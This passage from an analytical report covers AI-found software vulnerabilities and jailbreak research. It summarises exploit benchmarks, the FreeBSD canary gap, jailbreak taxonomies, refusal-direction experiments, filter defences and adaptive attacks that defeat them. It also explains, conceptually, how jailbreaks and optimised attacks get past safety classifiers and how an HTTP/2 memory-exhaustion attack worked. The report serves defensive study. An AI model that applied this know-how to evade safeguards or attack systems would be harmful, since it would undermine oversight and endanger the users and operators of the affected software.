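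ExploitGym contains direct evidence of such substitution. Mythos Preview gained unauthorised control in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used a different flaw from the one it had been given. GPT-5.5 did so in 90 of its 210. Usually the model came across a more useful flaw nearby while studying the original. In rarer cases it concluded that the original was unexploitable and searched the program for another. Patching only the original flaw would not have stopped these attacks. Some of the programs were old versions with flaws that the models may have encountered in training, so the rates would probably be lower against up-to-date software.

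Human exploit writers also work from a limited stock of steps. *Take a Deep Step into Linux Kernel Hardening Effectiveness* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) breaks down 121 public exploits for 102 Linux kernel flaws, all published since 2015, into 64 recurring steps, which it calls attack vectors. If these were spread evenly over the three phases of an attack and any step could follow any other, they would allow more than 9,000 three-step chains. Many combinations would not work in practice, but a model could produce novel chains for a long time using only these 64 steps.

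### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack tedious from defences that make it impossible by a given route. They call the effect of the first kind friction, and expect it to lose much of its value because models work through tedious steps quickly. They think hard barriers are still worth having.

If a defence leaves each attempt with a 1% chance of success, a person who gives up after 20 attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, while software that makes 500 attempts has a more than 99% chance. If the defence reduces the chance per attempt to zero, making more attempts doesn't help.

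Their examples of hard barriers are non-executable memory and the randomisation of kernel addresses. Randomisation is less clearly one, because it works only while the attacker can neither learn nor guess the address. Some agents in ExploitGym got past it in ordinary programs by guessing the few bits of an address that they still needed. With four unknown bits there are 16 possibilities, and 50 independent guesses include the right one 96% of the time. With 28 unknown bits there are 268 million, and 50 guesses will almost certainly miss. Randomisation can therefore be friction in one program and close to a hard barrier in another, depending on how many bits the attacker has to guess.

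A hard barrier also blocks only one route. Repeated attempts will never make the processor run code from non-executable memory, but return-oriented programming doesn't need it to. Persistence still helps the attacker search for another route. In one project, a thousand runs of Mythos Preview on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, at roughly $500 each. Few of these would be the flaw needed to complete a particular exploit chain, so the barrier still makes an attack considerably more expensive. How much more now depends on the cost of finding flaws, which has been falling.

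Persistence helps a capable model much more than a weak one. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per flaw in ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 solved about 15 tasks in the first half hour and almost none after that, while Mythos Preview was still solving new ones well after two hours. Lee and Brumley likewise found that the weaker models often got stuck with plenty of their allowance left. An attacker who runs a weak model a thousand times may therefore see the same failure every time, in which case the simple calculation that assumes a 1% chance per attempt doesn't apply.

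The failed remote attacks on Linux, which seem to be the best evidence for hard barriers, fit very strong friction almost as well. If the model had made 3,000 independent attempts and failed every time, the chance of success per attempt would probably be below 0.1%, by a standard statistical rule. It could still be above zero, and at 0.1%, another 3,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. The actual scans were not independent, and not all of them attempted exploitation, so they set a looser upper limit on the chance of success. A later model might also do better in the same number of attempts.

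Attackers can usually retry as often as they like only on their own copy of the target. On a victim's machine, a failed attempt may crash the program and alert somebody. A defence that forces the attacker to guess during the attack therefore keeps more of its value than one that only makes the exploit slow to write. Reliability matters so much because an attacker may get only one try, as Cheng and colleagues point out. The V8 exploit that worked almost every time removed this difficulty.

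### Gaps in coverage

A class-level defence that works perfectly where it applies can still leave gaps where it doesn't. Mythos Preview found such a gap in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. FreeBSD's network file service had contained a stack overflow for 17 years. The flaw let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server running the service. The model found the flaw and wrote the exploit after several hours of scanning, with no human help beyond the initial request. Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw only with human guidance.

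Stack canaries should have stopped this attack, but FreeBSD's compiler setting adds them only to functions with an array of characters, and the programmer had declared this array as integers. FreeBSD also didn't randomise the address of its kernel, so the attacker didn't need a second flaw to locate existing code. Carlini and colleagues say they might have judged the flaw unexploitable from the source code alone, because they would have expected a canary.

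The remaining obstacles were practical. The attack needed a value with about four billion possibilities, and the model narrowed these to a few guesses. Its attack code was also about five times too long for the available space, so the model split it across six requests. A person could have done this too, but for 17 years nobody is known to have looked closely enough at this function.

Thus, only the effort of finding a gap in a hard barrier protects it, and easy search weakens this kind of protection most. The repair can also be easy. FreeBSD could have used a broader compiler setting that adds canaries to functions like this one, so one change would cover every similar function in the kernel. Defenders need to check where the existing defence applies, but they don't need a new one for each gap.

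Such gaps are common in Linux. Hu and colleagues examined 51 defences for its kernel and judged 31 of them bypassable or obsolete. Of the 64 attack steps, 23 had no defence. Gaps also arise when people assemble and configure a system. Four of the ten Linux distributions they checked departed from sound settings, and four effective defences were underused. Kernels in real use may therefore be less protected than those in a benchmark.

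Mythos Preview found a memory-corruption flaw in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. A virtual machine monitor runs several customers' virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. Carlini and colleagues don't name the product because its makers had not yet fixed the flaw. Even when written in a memory-safe language, such a program has to communicate with the hardware, which works with raw memory addresses, so some of its code must do without the language's checks. The flaw was in one of these unchecked operations, and it let a hostile virtual machine write outside its own memory into the monitor's.

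An attacker could easily have used this to crash the monitor, and perhaps as one step in a longer attack, but the model failed to produce a working exploit. The gap is also easier to manage than FreeBSD's. Reviewers of a Rust program, for example, can concentrate on the sections marked as unchecked, whereas nothing in FreeBSD's source code marked the function that the compiler had left without a canary.

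## Jailbreak experiments: how many mechanisms, and which defences carry over

Software testers can make one minimal fix and see which attacks stop working. That test is hard to apply to jailbreaks because nobody can trace the weakness they exploit to a line of code. Developers train a language model to refuse harmful requests, and more training changes the whole model slightly rather than repairing one flaw. Researchers have instead sorted jailbreaks by how they seem to work, compared their effects inside the model, and trained defences on some jailbreaks to see which others they stop.

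### Two causes, seven families or seventeen mechanisms

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave the first causal account of jailbreaks in their 2023 paper *Jailbroken*. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Some jailbreaks exploit these competing objectives by setting one against the other. Others exploit mismatched generalisation, where a request takes a form, such as a rare language, that the model can understand but its safety training hardly covered. There are many such forms because a model learns its general abilities from far more text than developers use for safety training.

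The two causes need more than two repairs. Each is like the false assumption that a user's text will be treated only as data. SQL injection and cross-site scripting both exploit that assumption, but they need different repairs. Developers have no single change that would remove either cause without making the model less useful.

MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, uses much finer divisions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks that consist of a single text message into four families, eight categories and, at the lowest level, seventeen mechanisms. It assigns each attack to one mechanism, according to the main way the attack gets round the safeguards, so that two analysts should reach the same count.

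Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sorted jailbreaks into seven families and measured how often people used each one. They asked 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome to spend two hours attacking Minerva, a small model trained on Italian and English text. The students produced 1,364 conversations and achieved their goal in 185 of them. Impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 696 conversations (51%), attacks that give the model conflicting goals in 624, and encoding or obfuscation in 139.

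Most conversations had several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Counting each label as one observation gives an effective number of about five families at order 2. One family was very common, but the collection was much less concentrated than a reader might infer from the 51% figure.

Overlapping labels also make it hard to tell from the attack families how many defences are needed. Suppose a conversation combines a fictional scenario with a conflict of goals. If the attack needed both, a defence against either would have stopped it, but if each would have worked alone, the developer needs two defences. The labels show only that both were present. The MLCommons rule of assigning one mechanism to each attack makes counting simpler but hides this uncertainty.

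Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 34 published methods in *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* and also arrived at seven types. The matching number is a coincidence. Some of their types describe the attacker's tools, such as a second language model that writes the prompts, and attackers with different tools may exploit the same weakness. They rate a method's diversity mainly by how many variants it produces for one goal, counting more than 100 as high, so the rating largely measures surface diversity. They also found that most methods still depend on human strategies and tend to recycle fixed patterns.

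| Source | Number of groups | What separates the groups | Groups per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 2 causes | Why safety training fails | One or both |
| Maple and colleagues | 4 families, 8 categories, 17 mechanisms | How one message gets round the safeguards | One |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | 7 families | The strategies people use in a conversation | Often several |
| Xu and colleagues | 7 types | Partly the strategy, partly the attacker's tools | One |

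Applying such a taxonomy is also difficult. Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to name the techniques at work in 91 successful conversations. Even when they gave it the taxonomy, it found an average of only 26% of the family labels the researchers had assigned. If a company used a model to sort its attack logs, the company's count of mechanisms could depend heavily on the model's labelling errors.

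The mix of attacks varies greatly with the target. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, government testers and academic papers. Of these, 19 (68%) used ciphers, whereas encoding and obfuscation together appeared in 10% of the students' conversations. Most of the 28 came from experienced testers attacking models behind filters, and a cipher can hide a request from a filter. The students attacked a much weaker model, which might not have understood a cipher. Neither collection is a random sample of real attacks, so they don't show how common ciphers are in general.

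Zhu and colleagues also found that more capable models could read ciphers that weaker ones could not, so better models may have more forms of input that their safety training doesn't cover. A defender whose filter can read all the ciphers can treat them as one problem instead of blocking each new cipher separately.

Automated attackers can also broaden their range of strategies. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that rewarding variety led an attacking model to 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest earlier attackers. Ordinary embedding distance would largely have missed this difference because it mostly reflects the subject of the request. The strategies came from an existing list, so the count shows wider use of known strategies and could not have included one that nobody had yet described.

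### What different jailbreaks do inside a model

Jailbreaks that look unrelated might still have the same effect on the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in space and look for directions that correspond to some property, such as whether a request is harmful. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction associated with refusal in several open models. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse even harmless ones.

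Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, used such directions to test whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism. They began with 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and kept the types that worked well on each of four small open models. For each type, they calculated a vector from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained the jailbreak:

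v = (1/n) Σ (a_jailbreak − a_plain)

Here n is the number of pairs, and the two a terms are the model's middle-layer activations at the end of each prompt. The vector v is the average change in activations that this type of jailbreak causes.

Ball and colleagues then subtracted each vector while the model processed jailbreaks of the type it came from and of other types, all of which had previously succeeded. On average, 0% to 14% of them still worked, depending on the vector and the model. With a random vector of the same length, 57% to 71% still worked, and some of the failures were garbled answers. Even a vector from jailbreaks made of meaningless strings stopped jailbreaks written in ordinary English.

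This is good evidence that the jailbreaks have a common effect, but weaker evidence that they have a common cause. If every successful jailbreak moves the model away from refusing, any push back towards refusing could stop them all, even if they have different causes. That push would be useless as a defence if it made the model refuse nearly everything. The transfer test used only successful jailbreaks, so it didn't measure how many harmless requests the same change would block.

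Ball and colleagues looked for a more specific explanation and found that most of the effective jailbreaks made the model represent the request as less harmful. But the size of this reduction did not predict success. One type succeeded 97% of the time against the model Qwen with only a modest reduction, so they concluded that jailbreaks may work through more than one mechanism. They left out all multi-turn attacks and two common encodings, so their result covers few of the cipher attacks that make up most of Zhu's collection.

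Later studies support both a common effect and different routes to it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreaks lower activity along the refusal direction, which fits a common effect. *HARC* (2026) compared three methods and found that giving the model a persona suppressed refusal but not recognition of harm, rewording the request suppressed recognition but not refusal, and disguising the request as code suppressed both. An expert who examined several kinds of attack for *NeuroBreak* (2025) found that some shared a pathway while reworded instructions took another, though this was one person's case study. Even the single refusal direction may be a simplification, because *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites work that found several independent ones.

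*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence against one shared mechanism. The researchers made 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 methods and trained probes (small classifiers that take a model's activations as input) to predict which attempts would succeed. On methods included in training, the probes were at least 70% accurate for all five models and more than 80% accurate for three. The researchers then repeatedly trained the probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model with little safety training, for which the probes transferred better.

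Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks use distinct internal mechanisms. Their test can't fully establish this, since a probe may fail on a new method simply because it has learned features specific to the old ones. For example, a probe that detects signs of role-play will miss a cipher, even if both eventually suppress refusal in the same way. Ball's experiment changed the model and observed whether it refused, so it is better evidence about this last step, the suppression of refusal. Kirch's is better evidence about whether detectors trained on known jailbreaks will recognise new ones, which they usually failed to do.

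A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests and 20 open models. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and had another model score how harmful and helpful each answer was. They measured a jailbreak's strength by its average score on the first model and its success by its best score on the second. To measure how similar two models were, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and, for each prompt, listed the 100 others whose representations were closest to it in each model. They then measured how much the two models' lists overlapped.

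A jailbreak was more likely to transfer from one model to another when it was stronger on the first and when the two models were more similar. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer. When Angell and colleagues trained one model to resemble another more closely, transfer between them increased, which suggests that similarity itself increases transfer.

Angell and colleagues see this as a sign of a fundamental flaw in how models represent text, not only of gaps in safety training. But the experiment shows how many models share a weakness, not how many weaknesses there are. If 20 similar models shared the same 17 weaknesses, jailbreaks would transfer easily between them and a defender would still have 17 problems. The experiment better supports their recommendation to use filters outside the model, since safety training alone may leave many similar models with the same weaknesses.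 A company can inspect and update these filters separately.

### Training a filter from one example

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a defence against a few jailbreaks carries over to many. They assumed that no defence will stop every attack, and asked how well a company could block a whole strategy after seeing one or a few successful attacks that used it. Their defence was a filter that screens each message and blocks suspected jailbreaks before they reach the main model.

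The experiment used six published jailbreak strategies, ranging from ciphers to conversations that approach a forbidden subject gradually. Each strategy had three sets of attacks. The defence could learn from the first set and was tested on the second. The third set used an altered version of the strategy, such as a different cipher. Each set covered 100 harmful requests, and no request appeared in more than one set. The filter protected three models in turn, including GPT-4o.

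One example is not enough to train a filter, so Peng and colleagues used a technique they call proliferation. They gave a language model an example of a jailbreak and had it write 1,000 imitations per strategy, using the same strategy with other harmful requests. They then trained the filter on these imitations and ordinary messages from real users.

After retraining on one example of each strategy, the filter cut the success rate of unseen attacks by 99.6% (a factor of more than 240), and that of altered strategies by 93.6% (a factor of more than 15). The attacks that still got through were therefore concentrated among the altered strategies, but the filter had learned more than the wording of its examples.

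Peng and colleagues also tried four other defences, one of which had a language model write regular expressions. These rules match patterns of characters, like the signatures that failed against rewritten malware. They cut the success of unseen attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but lost much more of their effect on the altered strategies than the retrained filter did. Both defences learned from the same imitations, so the difference came from what each could learn from them.

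When the filter trained on the original examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over both test sets. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, the figure fell to about 1.3%, even though many of the imitations were poor copies. The imitating model's ability had a smaller effect, although attacks on the filter succeeded about 40% less often with the strongest model than with the weakest.

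Cheap variants therefore help defenders as well as attackers. In the earlier cost illustration, closing one mechanism cost $20,000. Suppose collecting an example, generating the imitations and retraining the filter cost $1,000 per mechanism instead. With 10,000 variants and $50 per signature, the break-even point would rise from 25 mechanisms to 500. A defender could then afford to treat each of the seventeen MLCommons mechanisms separately, as long as someone noticed an example of each.

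With this protection, the filter refused only slightly more ordinary messages in testing than before. Peng and colleagues had set its threshold to keep its refusal rate on the training data the same. They note that this result may be too optimistic, because the ordinary messages in the training and test sets came from the same collection, so the filter had also learned what that collection looks like.

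A more important limit is that the filter had seen an example of every strategy in the test. The experiment shows that a defence carries over to new variants and modest alterations of a known strategy. To find out whether it carries over to a new strategy, researchers would have to train the filter on five strategies and test it on the sixth. Kirch's results with held-out methods suggest that the filter would do noticeably worse, although those results come from probes that read activations, which are a different kind of detector.

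This defence also depends on someone noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that a company could identify harmful answers after sending them, perhaps with checks that are too slow to run during a conversation. They consider the approach most suitable when a single harmful answer does little damage, or when an attacker needs many answers over a long period. The defence comes too late when one answer could contribute to a catastrophe, because it begins only after an attack has succeeded.

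Even a defence that holds the success rate to 1.3% slows attackers rather than stopping them, since 100 independent attempts at that rate would include at least one success 73% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, because a filter that recognises one version will probably recognise the next.

### Filtering by content instead of form

A filter can look for the form of a jailbreak or for the harmful content the attacker wants. The MLCommons results suggest why the distinction matters. Maple and colleagues put 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first as plain questions and then rewritten with 11 jailbreak methods. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% for the plain questions to 18.7% for the jailbreaks, but three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks.

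One possible explanation is that those models had learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, regardless of its content. Maple and colleagues also suggest that the models may have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or that the automatic judge made mistakes. They warn that a model trained to reject the form of a jailbreak may also refuse harmless requests in that form. Such training would not teach the model to refuse harmful requests in forms it had not seen.

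Maple and colleagues treat attack mechanisms and kinds of harm as separate dimensions, since any mechanism can in principle serve any harmful purpose. Their taxonomy has 17 mechanisms and their test covered 11 kinds of harm, which makes 187 combinations. A defender could try to build filters for all 17 mechanisms or for all 11 harms. An eighteenth mechanism would add 11 combinations, but a defender who filters by harm would need no new filter as long as the existing ones could still interpret the text.

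Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), take this second approach. The researchers wrote a set of rules, called a constitution, that describes harmful and acceptable content in a field such as chemical weapons. A language model used the rules to generate training examples, which the researchers varied with translations and the styles of known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier to check the user's messages and another to check the answer as the model writes it.

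Testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of the defence. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets answers to most of a list of forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. A later version was more practical to run, although it still increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

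*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that judges the question and answer together, because an answer can look harmless out of context. Small classifiers check all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to more expensive ones. The system costs a fortieth as much to run as the researchers' first classifier of this kind. It refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or about 500 requests per million, compared with an additional 3,800 per million under the 2025 version. In 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

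Like the behavioural rules that detected rewritten malware, these filters look for what the attacker is trying to achieve. A successful jailbreak has to produce harmful information that the attacker can use, and the filters look for that information however much the wording around it varies.

They also share the weaknesses of behavioural rules. An attacker can ask for an answer in code or spread a harmful project over several innocent-looking questions, so the filter must be able to interpret anything the attacker can. It also needs a clear line between harmful and harmless content. That line is easier to draw for detailed weapons instructions than for fraud, because a fraudulent letter may be almost identical to an honest one. A company can therefore filter a few dangerous subjects with few drawbacks, but it can't assume that refusal rates would stay the same if the filter covered every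 kind of harm.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks, usually made before the defence existed. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers on most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero.

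Peng and colleagues noted in 2024 that attackers publicly broke several promising defences within hours of their release. The same risk applies to their own filter. They chose the altered strategies in advance and did not adapt any of them to what the filter had learned. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the method might design a strategy around it.

Adaptive attacks can also get past content filters. Zhu and colleagues found that most of the jailbreaks they tested rarely got past Anthropic's deployed classifier, but one attack optimised automatically against it succeeded 92% to 100% of the time.

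The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Hours of testing by people measure how hard it was for those people to get past the filter, and an automated search may try attacks that they never would. The result applies to one kind of searcher, as does a fuzzer's estimate of unseen bugs. A company has to test its filter with automated attackers to learn how it will perform against them.

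An adaptive attack may succeed by exploiting a weakness in the filter, with the request almost unchanged, rather than by finding a new way to influence the main model. The filter is itself a trained model, so adding one removes some attack mechanisms and introduces others. Thousands of working inputs can exploit the same filter weakness, so, as in fuzzing, the number of successful attacks is a poor guide to the number of weaknesses.

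A defender can learn more by retraining the filter and letting the attacker try again. If the next search succeeds just as quickly, the retraining was in effect a per-instance defence that blocked only particular inputs. If each search takes much longer than the last, the defender is probably removing weaknesses faster than the attacker can find them. A single success rate can't distinguish these cases.

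Automated searches also carry a risk of detection that tests of single messages don't measure. An attacker who optimises against a filter needs many attempts, and the filter blocks a large share of the early ones. A company that monitors whole accounts can notice a long run of blocked requests and suspend the account before the search succeeds. Attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts, but this makes the search slower and more expensive.

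That protection disappears if attackers can search in private. Angell's results show that an attacker can develop a jailbreak on an open model and use it on a similar closed one, so the closed model's owner may see only the finished attack. A filter is harder to copy if the company keeps it private and separate from the model. The attacker has to do at least part of the search on the company's service, where every failed attempt gives the company a chance to notice. This defence doesn't work for open models, because people who download one can run it without the filter.

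## Records of AI-found vulnerabilities and AI-assisted attacks

Experiments measure what models can do when researchers choose the target, while public records cover the flaws AI has found in software people depend on and the attacks criminals and spies have carried out with its help. Much of the analysis comes from firms with a commercial interest. Securin, VulnCheck and Palo Alto Networks, which owns Unit 42, sell security products or services, and Anthropic sells models that find flaws. But Anthropic also publishes a list of individual flaws, which anyone can sort and count.

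### Memory corruption and injection

*Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026), an analysis for Securin, compared about 185 flaws credited to AI with 1,654 flaws from 2026 that had a public exploit. Memory corruption accounted for 57.7% of the weakness labels on the AI-found flaws and 9.5% of those on the flaws with exploits. Injection accounted for 3.8% and 24.3%, respectively. The article's summary gives somewhat different percentages, such as 50.1% instead of 57.7%, but the gap is wide in both versions.

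Verma calls the flaws with public exploits "weaponized", but attackers haven't necessarily used them. Researchers publish exploits too, and only 208 of the 40,323 flaws in Securin's 2026 data were on the company's list of vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. Skilled attackers also seem to use memory corruption much more than the 9.5% suggests, since it was involved in about 35% of the zero-days Google tracked in 2025.

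| Set of flaws | Number | Memory corruption | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-found (Securin) | about 185 | 57.7% | 3.8% |
| With a public exploit (Securin) | 1,654 | 9.5% | 24.3% |
| All 2026 flaws (Securin) | 40,323 | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| Public CVE records from Anthropic's models | 95 | 68% | 6% |
| Unit 42's scan | 14,090 | 4.0%, including calculation errors | No single figure |

Anthropic's list (2026) agrees with Securin's figures. On 2 November it contained 95 public CVE records, including 65 for memory-safety flaws and 6 for injection.

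Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* reports nearly the opposite result. In two months, the team's automated system used several models to scan 3,915 open-source projects and produced 14,090 findings. Only 557 were memory or calculation errors. Together with resource-management and denial-of-service flaws, which fuzzers also find easily, they made up 8% of the findings. The other 92% were mostly logic flaws and failures to control input. Examples include missing permission checks, code injection and path traversal, in which an attacker tricks a program into opening a file outside the permitted folder.

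The programming languages explain part of the difference. Only 39 of Unit 42's projects were in C or C++, where memory corruption is most common, while 3,833 were in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript. In Anthropic's list, 44 of the 95 records concern just four C or C++ programs (wolfSSL, LibreOffice, FreeRDP and Wireshark).

Programming language can't be the whole explanation, though. Unit 42 found 1,925 flaws in C and C++ projects. Even if all 557 of its memory and calculation errors were among them, they would make up 29% of those flaws, far below the 68% in Anthropic's list.

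Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the available oracles. With a tool such as AddressSanitizer, a model can quickly confirm a memory error. Two titles in Anthropic's list include the name of a source file that belongs to this family of tools. No general tool can detect when a program has let the wrong person read a file, because that depends on what the program's designers intended.

Unit 42 dealt with this by giving its models specific questions, such as whether a user's input could reach a file operation, a database query or a system command. The models then had to write a working demonstration of each flaw, which the system replayed in a clean environment. The questions closely match several of the classes the scan found, so different questions would probably have produced a different mix.

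Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) similarly found, from other data, that AI is changing the types of flaws people discover. According to Help Net Security, half of the flaws that Google classed as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google attributes this largely to research programmes, which often use AI to audit infrastructure and sensitive permission boundaries.

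The class percentages are therefore weak evidence of what models can and can't find. They are also a poor test for new mechanisms, because the analysts sorted every flaw into existing classes.

### How much different searches overlap

Unit 42 also ran several models on the same 14 projects. The most productive model found 235 flaws, including 185 that no other model found. The least productive found 139, including 93 that no other model found. These two models therefore had at most 46 flaws in common, so capture-recapture estimates a total of at least 235 × 139/46, or about 710 flaws. The estimate could be too high if the models specialised in different parts of the code, but it suggests that even the most productive model missed most of the flaws.

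Only 85 of the 14,090 findings in the main scan matched flaws in public sources. But independent searchers sometimes find the same important flaw. The newsletter AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model in August to find PHP2Shell, a pair of serious flaws in the web language PHP. Another team found the same flaws days later with a Google model.

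These counts also depend on what people accept as a vulnerability. Anthropic's outside reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they checked, while Unit 42 relied on automatic validation until a final human review. Maintainers can be stricter. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used file-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner.

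### How many AI-found flaws attackers have used

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) combines a University of California, Berkeley dataset of AI-found flaws with security researcher Patrick Garrity's list of flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck had evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities in the combined set, or 1.3%. The overall rate for the half-year was 1.4%, so the company concluded that attackers exploit AI-found flaws about as often as others.

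The two rates in that comparison measure different things. The 1.4% comes from dividing 495 newly exploited flaws by the number of CVE records published in the same six months, which must have been about 35,000. But when attackers first used them, 148 of the 495 flaws had been public for more than a year, 156 for between 32 days and a year, and only about 190 for 31 days or less. The rate for recently published flaws was therefore between about 0.5% and 1%.

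If most of the AI-found flaws were also recent, attackers exploited them somewhat more often than other new flaws, but with only 14 cases, the difference could be due to chance. In Verma's data, which include even fewer cases, attackers also exploited AI-found flaws more often (4 of 185, or 2.2%) than 2026 flaws overall (0.5%). A higher rate would not be surprising, because researchers tend to use AI to search widely used software, which attackers also prefer to target.

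The count of 14 will probably rise. Among the flaws that attackers began to exploit in the half-year, the median delay after publication was 80 days, and The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* notes that the main bug-hunting programmes didn't start until April and May. VulnCheck's newer count, from 9 November, covers only the 442 flaws attributable to Anthropic. Attackers had exploited two of them, or about 0.5%.

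Several of the exploited flaws belong to familiar classes. One was a command injection in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, found by an AI agent from the company Hacktron. According to Help Net Security, one group of attackers used it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within a week. Another, an SQL injection in the publishing system Ghost, was the first of Anthropic's findings that VulnCheck confirmed attackers had used, even though only six of the public CVE records in Anthropic's list are for injection flaws. Attackers seem to choose flaws that are easy to reach and exploit, regardless of how common the class is among AI discoveries.

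Counts of public exploits are a much less reliable sign of danger. Verma reports that 29 of the AI-found flaws had a public exploit, almost four times the usual rate, and that 37 exploits were published for a single flaw in the web server nginx in little more than a week. One patch for that flaw should stop all 37.

Many such exploits may not work. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 flaws from 2025 and linked much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of it broken or misleading. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake AI-written exploits are now common for high-profile flaws. A defender who judged the threat by the number of exploits would often be counting surface diversity.

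### What was new in four cases

Individual cases show more clearly which parts of an attack were new. Only two of the four below involve confirmed use by attackers.

| Case | What was new | What was already known | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals' bypass of two-factor login | The specific vulnerability | The class, a logic flaw in authentication | A patch for one program |
| HTTP/2 Bomb, which exhausts a web server's memory | The combination, and a way past an existing limit | Both underlying techniques | A limit on the number of headers, plus a time limit |
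| Forged administrator logins on Rejetto's file server | The specific vulnerability | The class, predictable random numbers | A secure source of randomness |
| Seven builds of the FunkSec ransomware | The program files | The shared code and its behaviour | Existing behavioural detection |

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the two-factor case, the first in which the group believes attackers used AI to build a zero-day exploit. Two-factor authentication requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The criminals' script bypassed the second check in a popular web-based tool for administering computers, but it still needed a valid username and password. The flaw was a fixed exception that the tool's developer had written into the code, assuming that certain requests were trustworthy.

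The criminals planned to use the script against many victims, but Google found it and worked with the tool's maker to fix the flaw. Google says this may have prevented the attack, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes probably also interfered with it. The case is good evidence that AI can help criminals prepare a zero-day attack, but it doesn't show that this attack harmed anyone.

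The vulnerability was new in the same limited sense as most zero-days that human attackers have used. A fuzzer would probably miss it, because the program works as written but accepts a request it should reject. A language model can compare the exception with the rest of the login code and find the contradiction. Like the logic flaws that Mythos Preview found, each exception needs its own patch, so defenders will have more work if models make these exceptions easy to find.

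*Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb* (Luong, Phan and Lam, 2026) describes an attack discovered by researchers. The Calif team credits OpenAI's coding agent Codex with combining two techniques known for about a decade. HTTP/2 is a protocol that browsers use to request web pages. Each request carries headers, which are short pieces of information about it. To save bandwidth, a browser can refer to an earlier header with a single byte, and the server then makes a full copy. The first technique exploits this to make the server use far more memory than the attacker sends in data. The second keeps the request open so that the server can't release the memory.

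The combination matters because the memory in use depends on both how fast the server allocates memory and how long it holds it. Suppose an attacker sends one megabyte per second and each byte takes up 70 bytes of memory on the server. The attack ties up only 7 megabytes if the server releases the memory after a tenth of a second, but 4.2 gigabytes if the server holds it for a minute. In the researchers' tests, one client filled 32 gigabytes on an nginx server in about 45 seconds, and some other servers filled faster.

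Servers already limited the total size of headers to defend against the older attack. Codex's version used almost empty headers, which stayed under the size limit but made the server use memory on its own bookkeeping for each one. Some servers also limited the number of headers but didn't count all the pieces of a cookie. Both parts of the attack were old, but for a defender who relied on these limits, it was as serious as an attack with a new mechanism.

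The flaw was simple to fix. The makers of nginx released a limit on the number of headers a day after they responded to the report, copying it from freenginx, a separate version of nginx that already had one. Apache's developers fixed their server the day they heard about the problem. Luong and colleagues then studied the published fixes and found that three other servers were vulnerable. They blame the HTTP/2 specification, since five independent teams had followed it and made the same mistake. The single mechanism needed five patches, all based on much the same idea.

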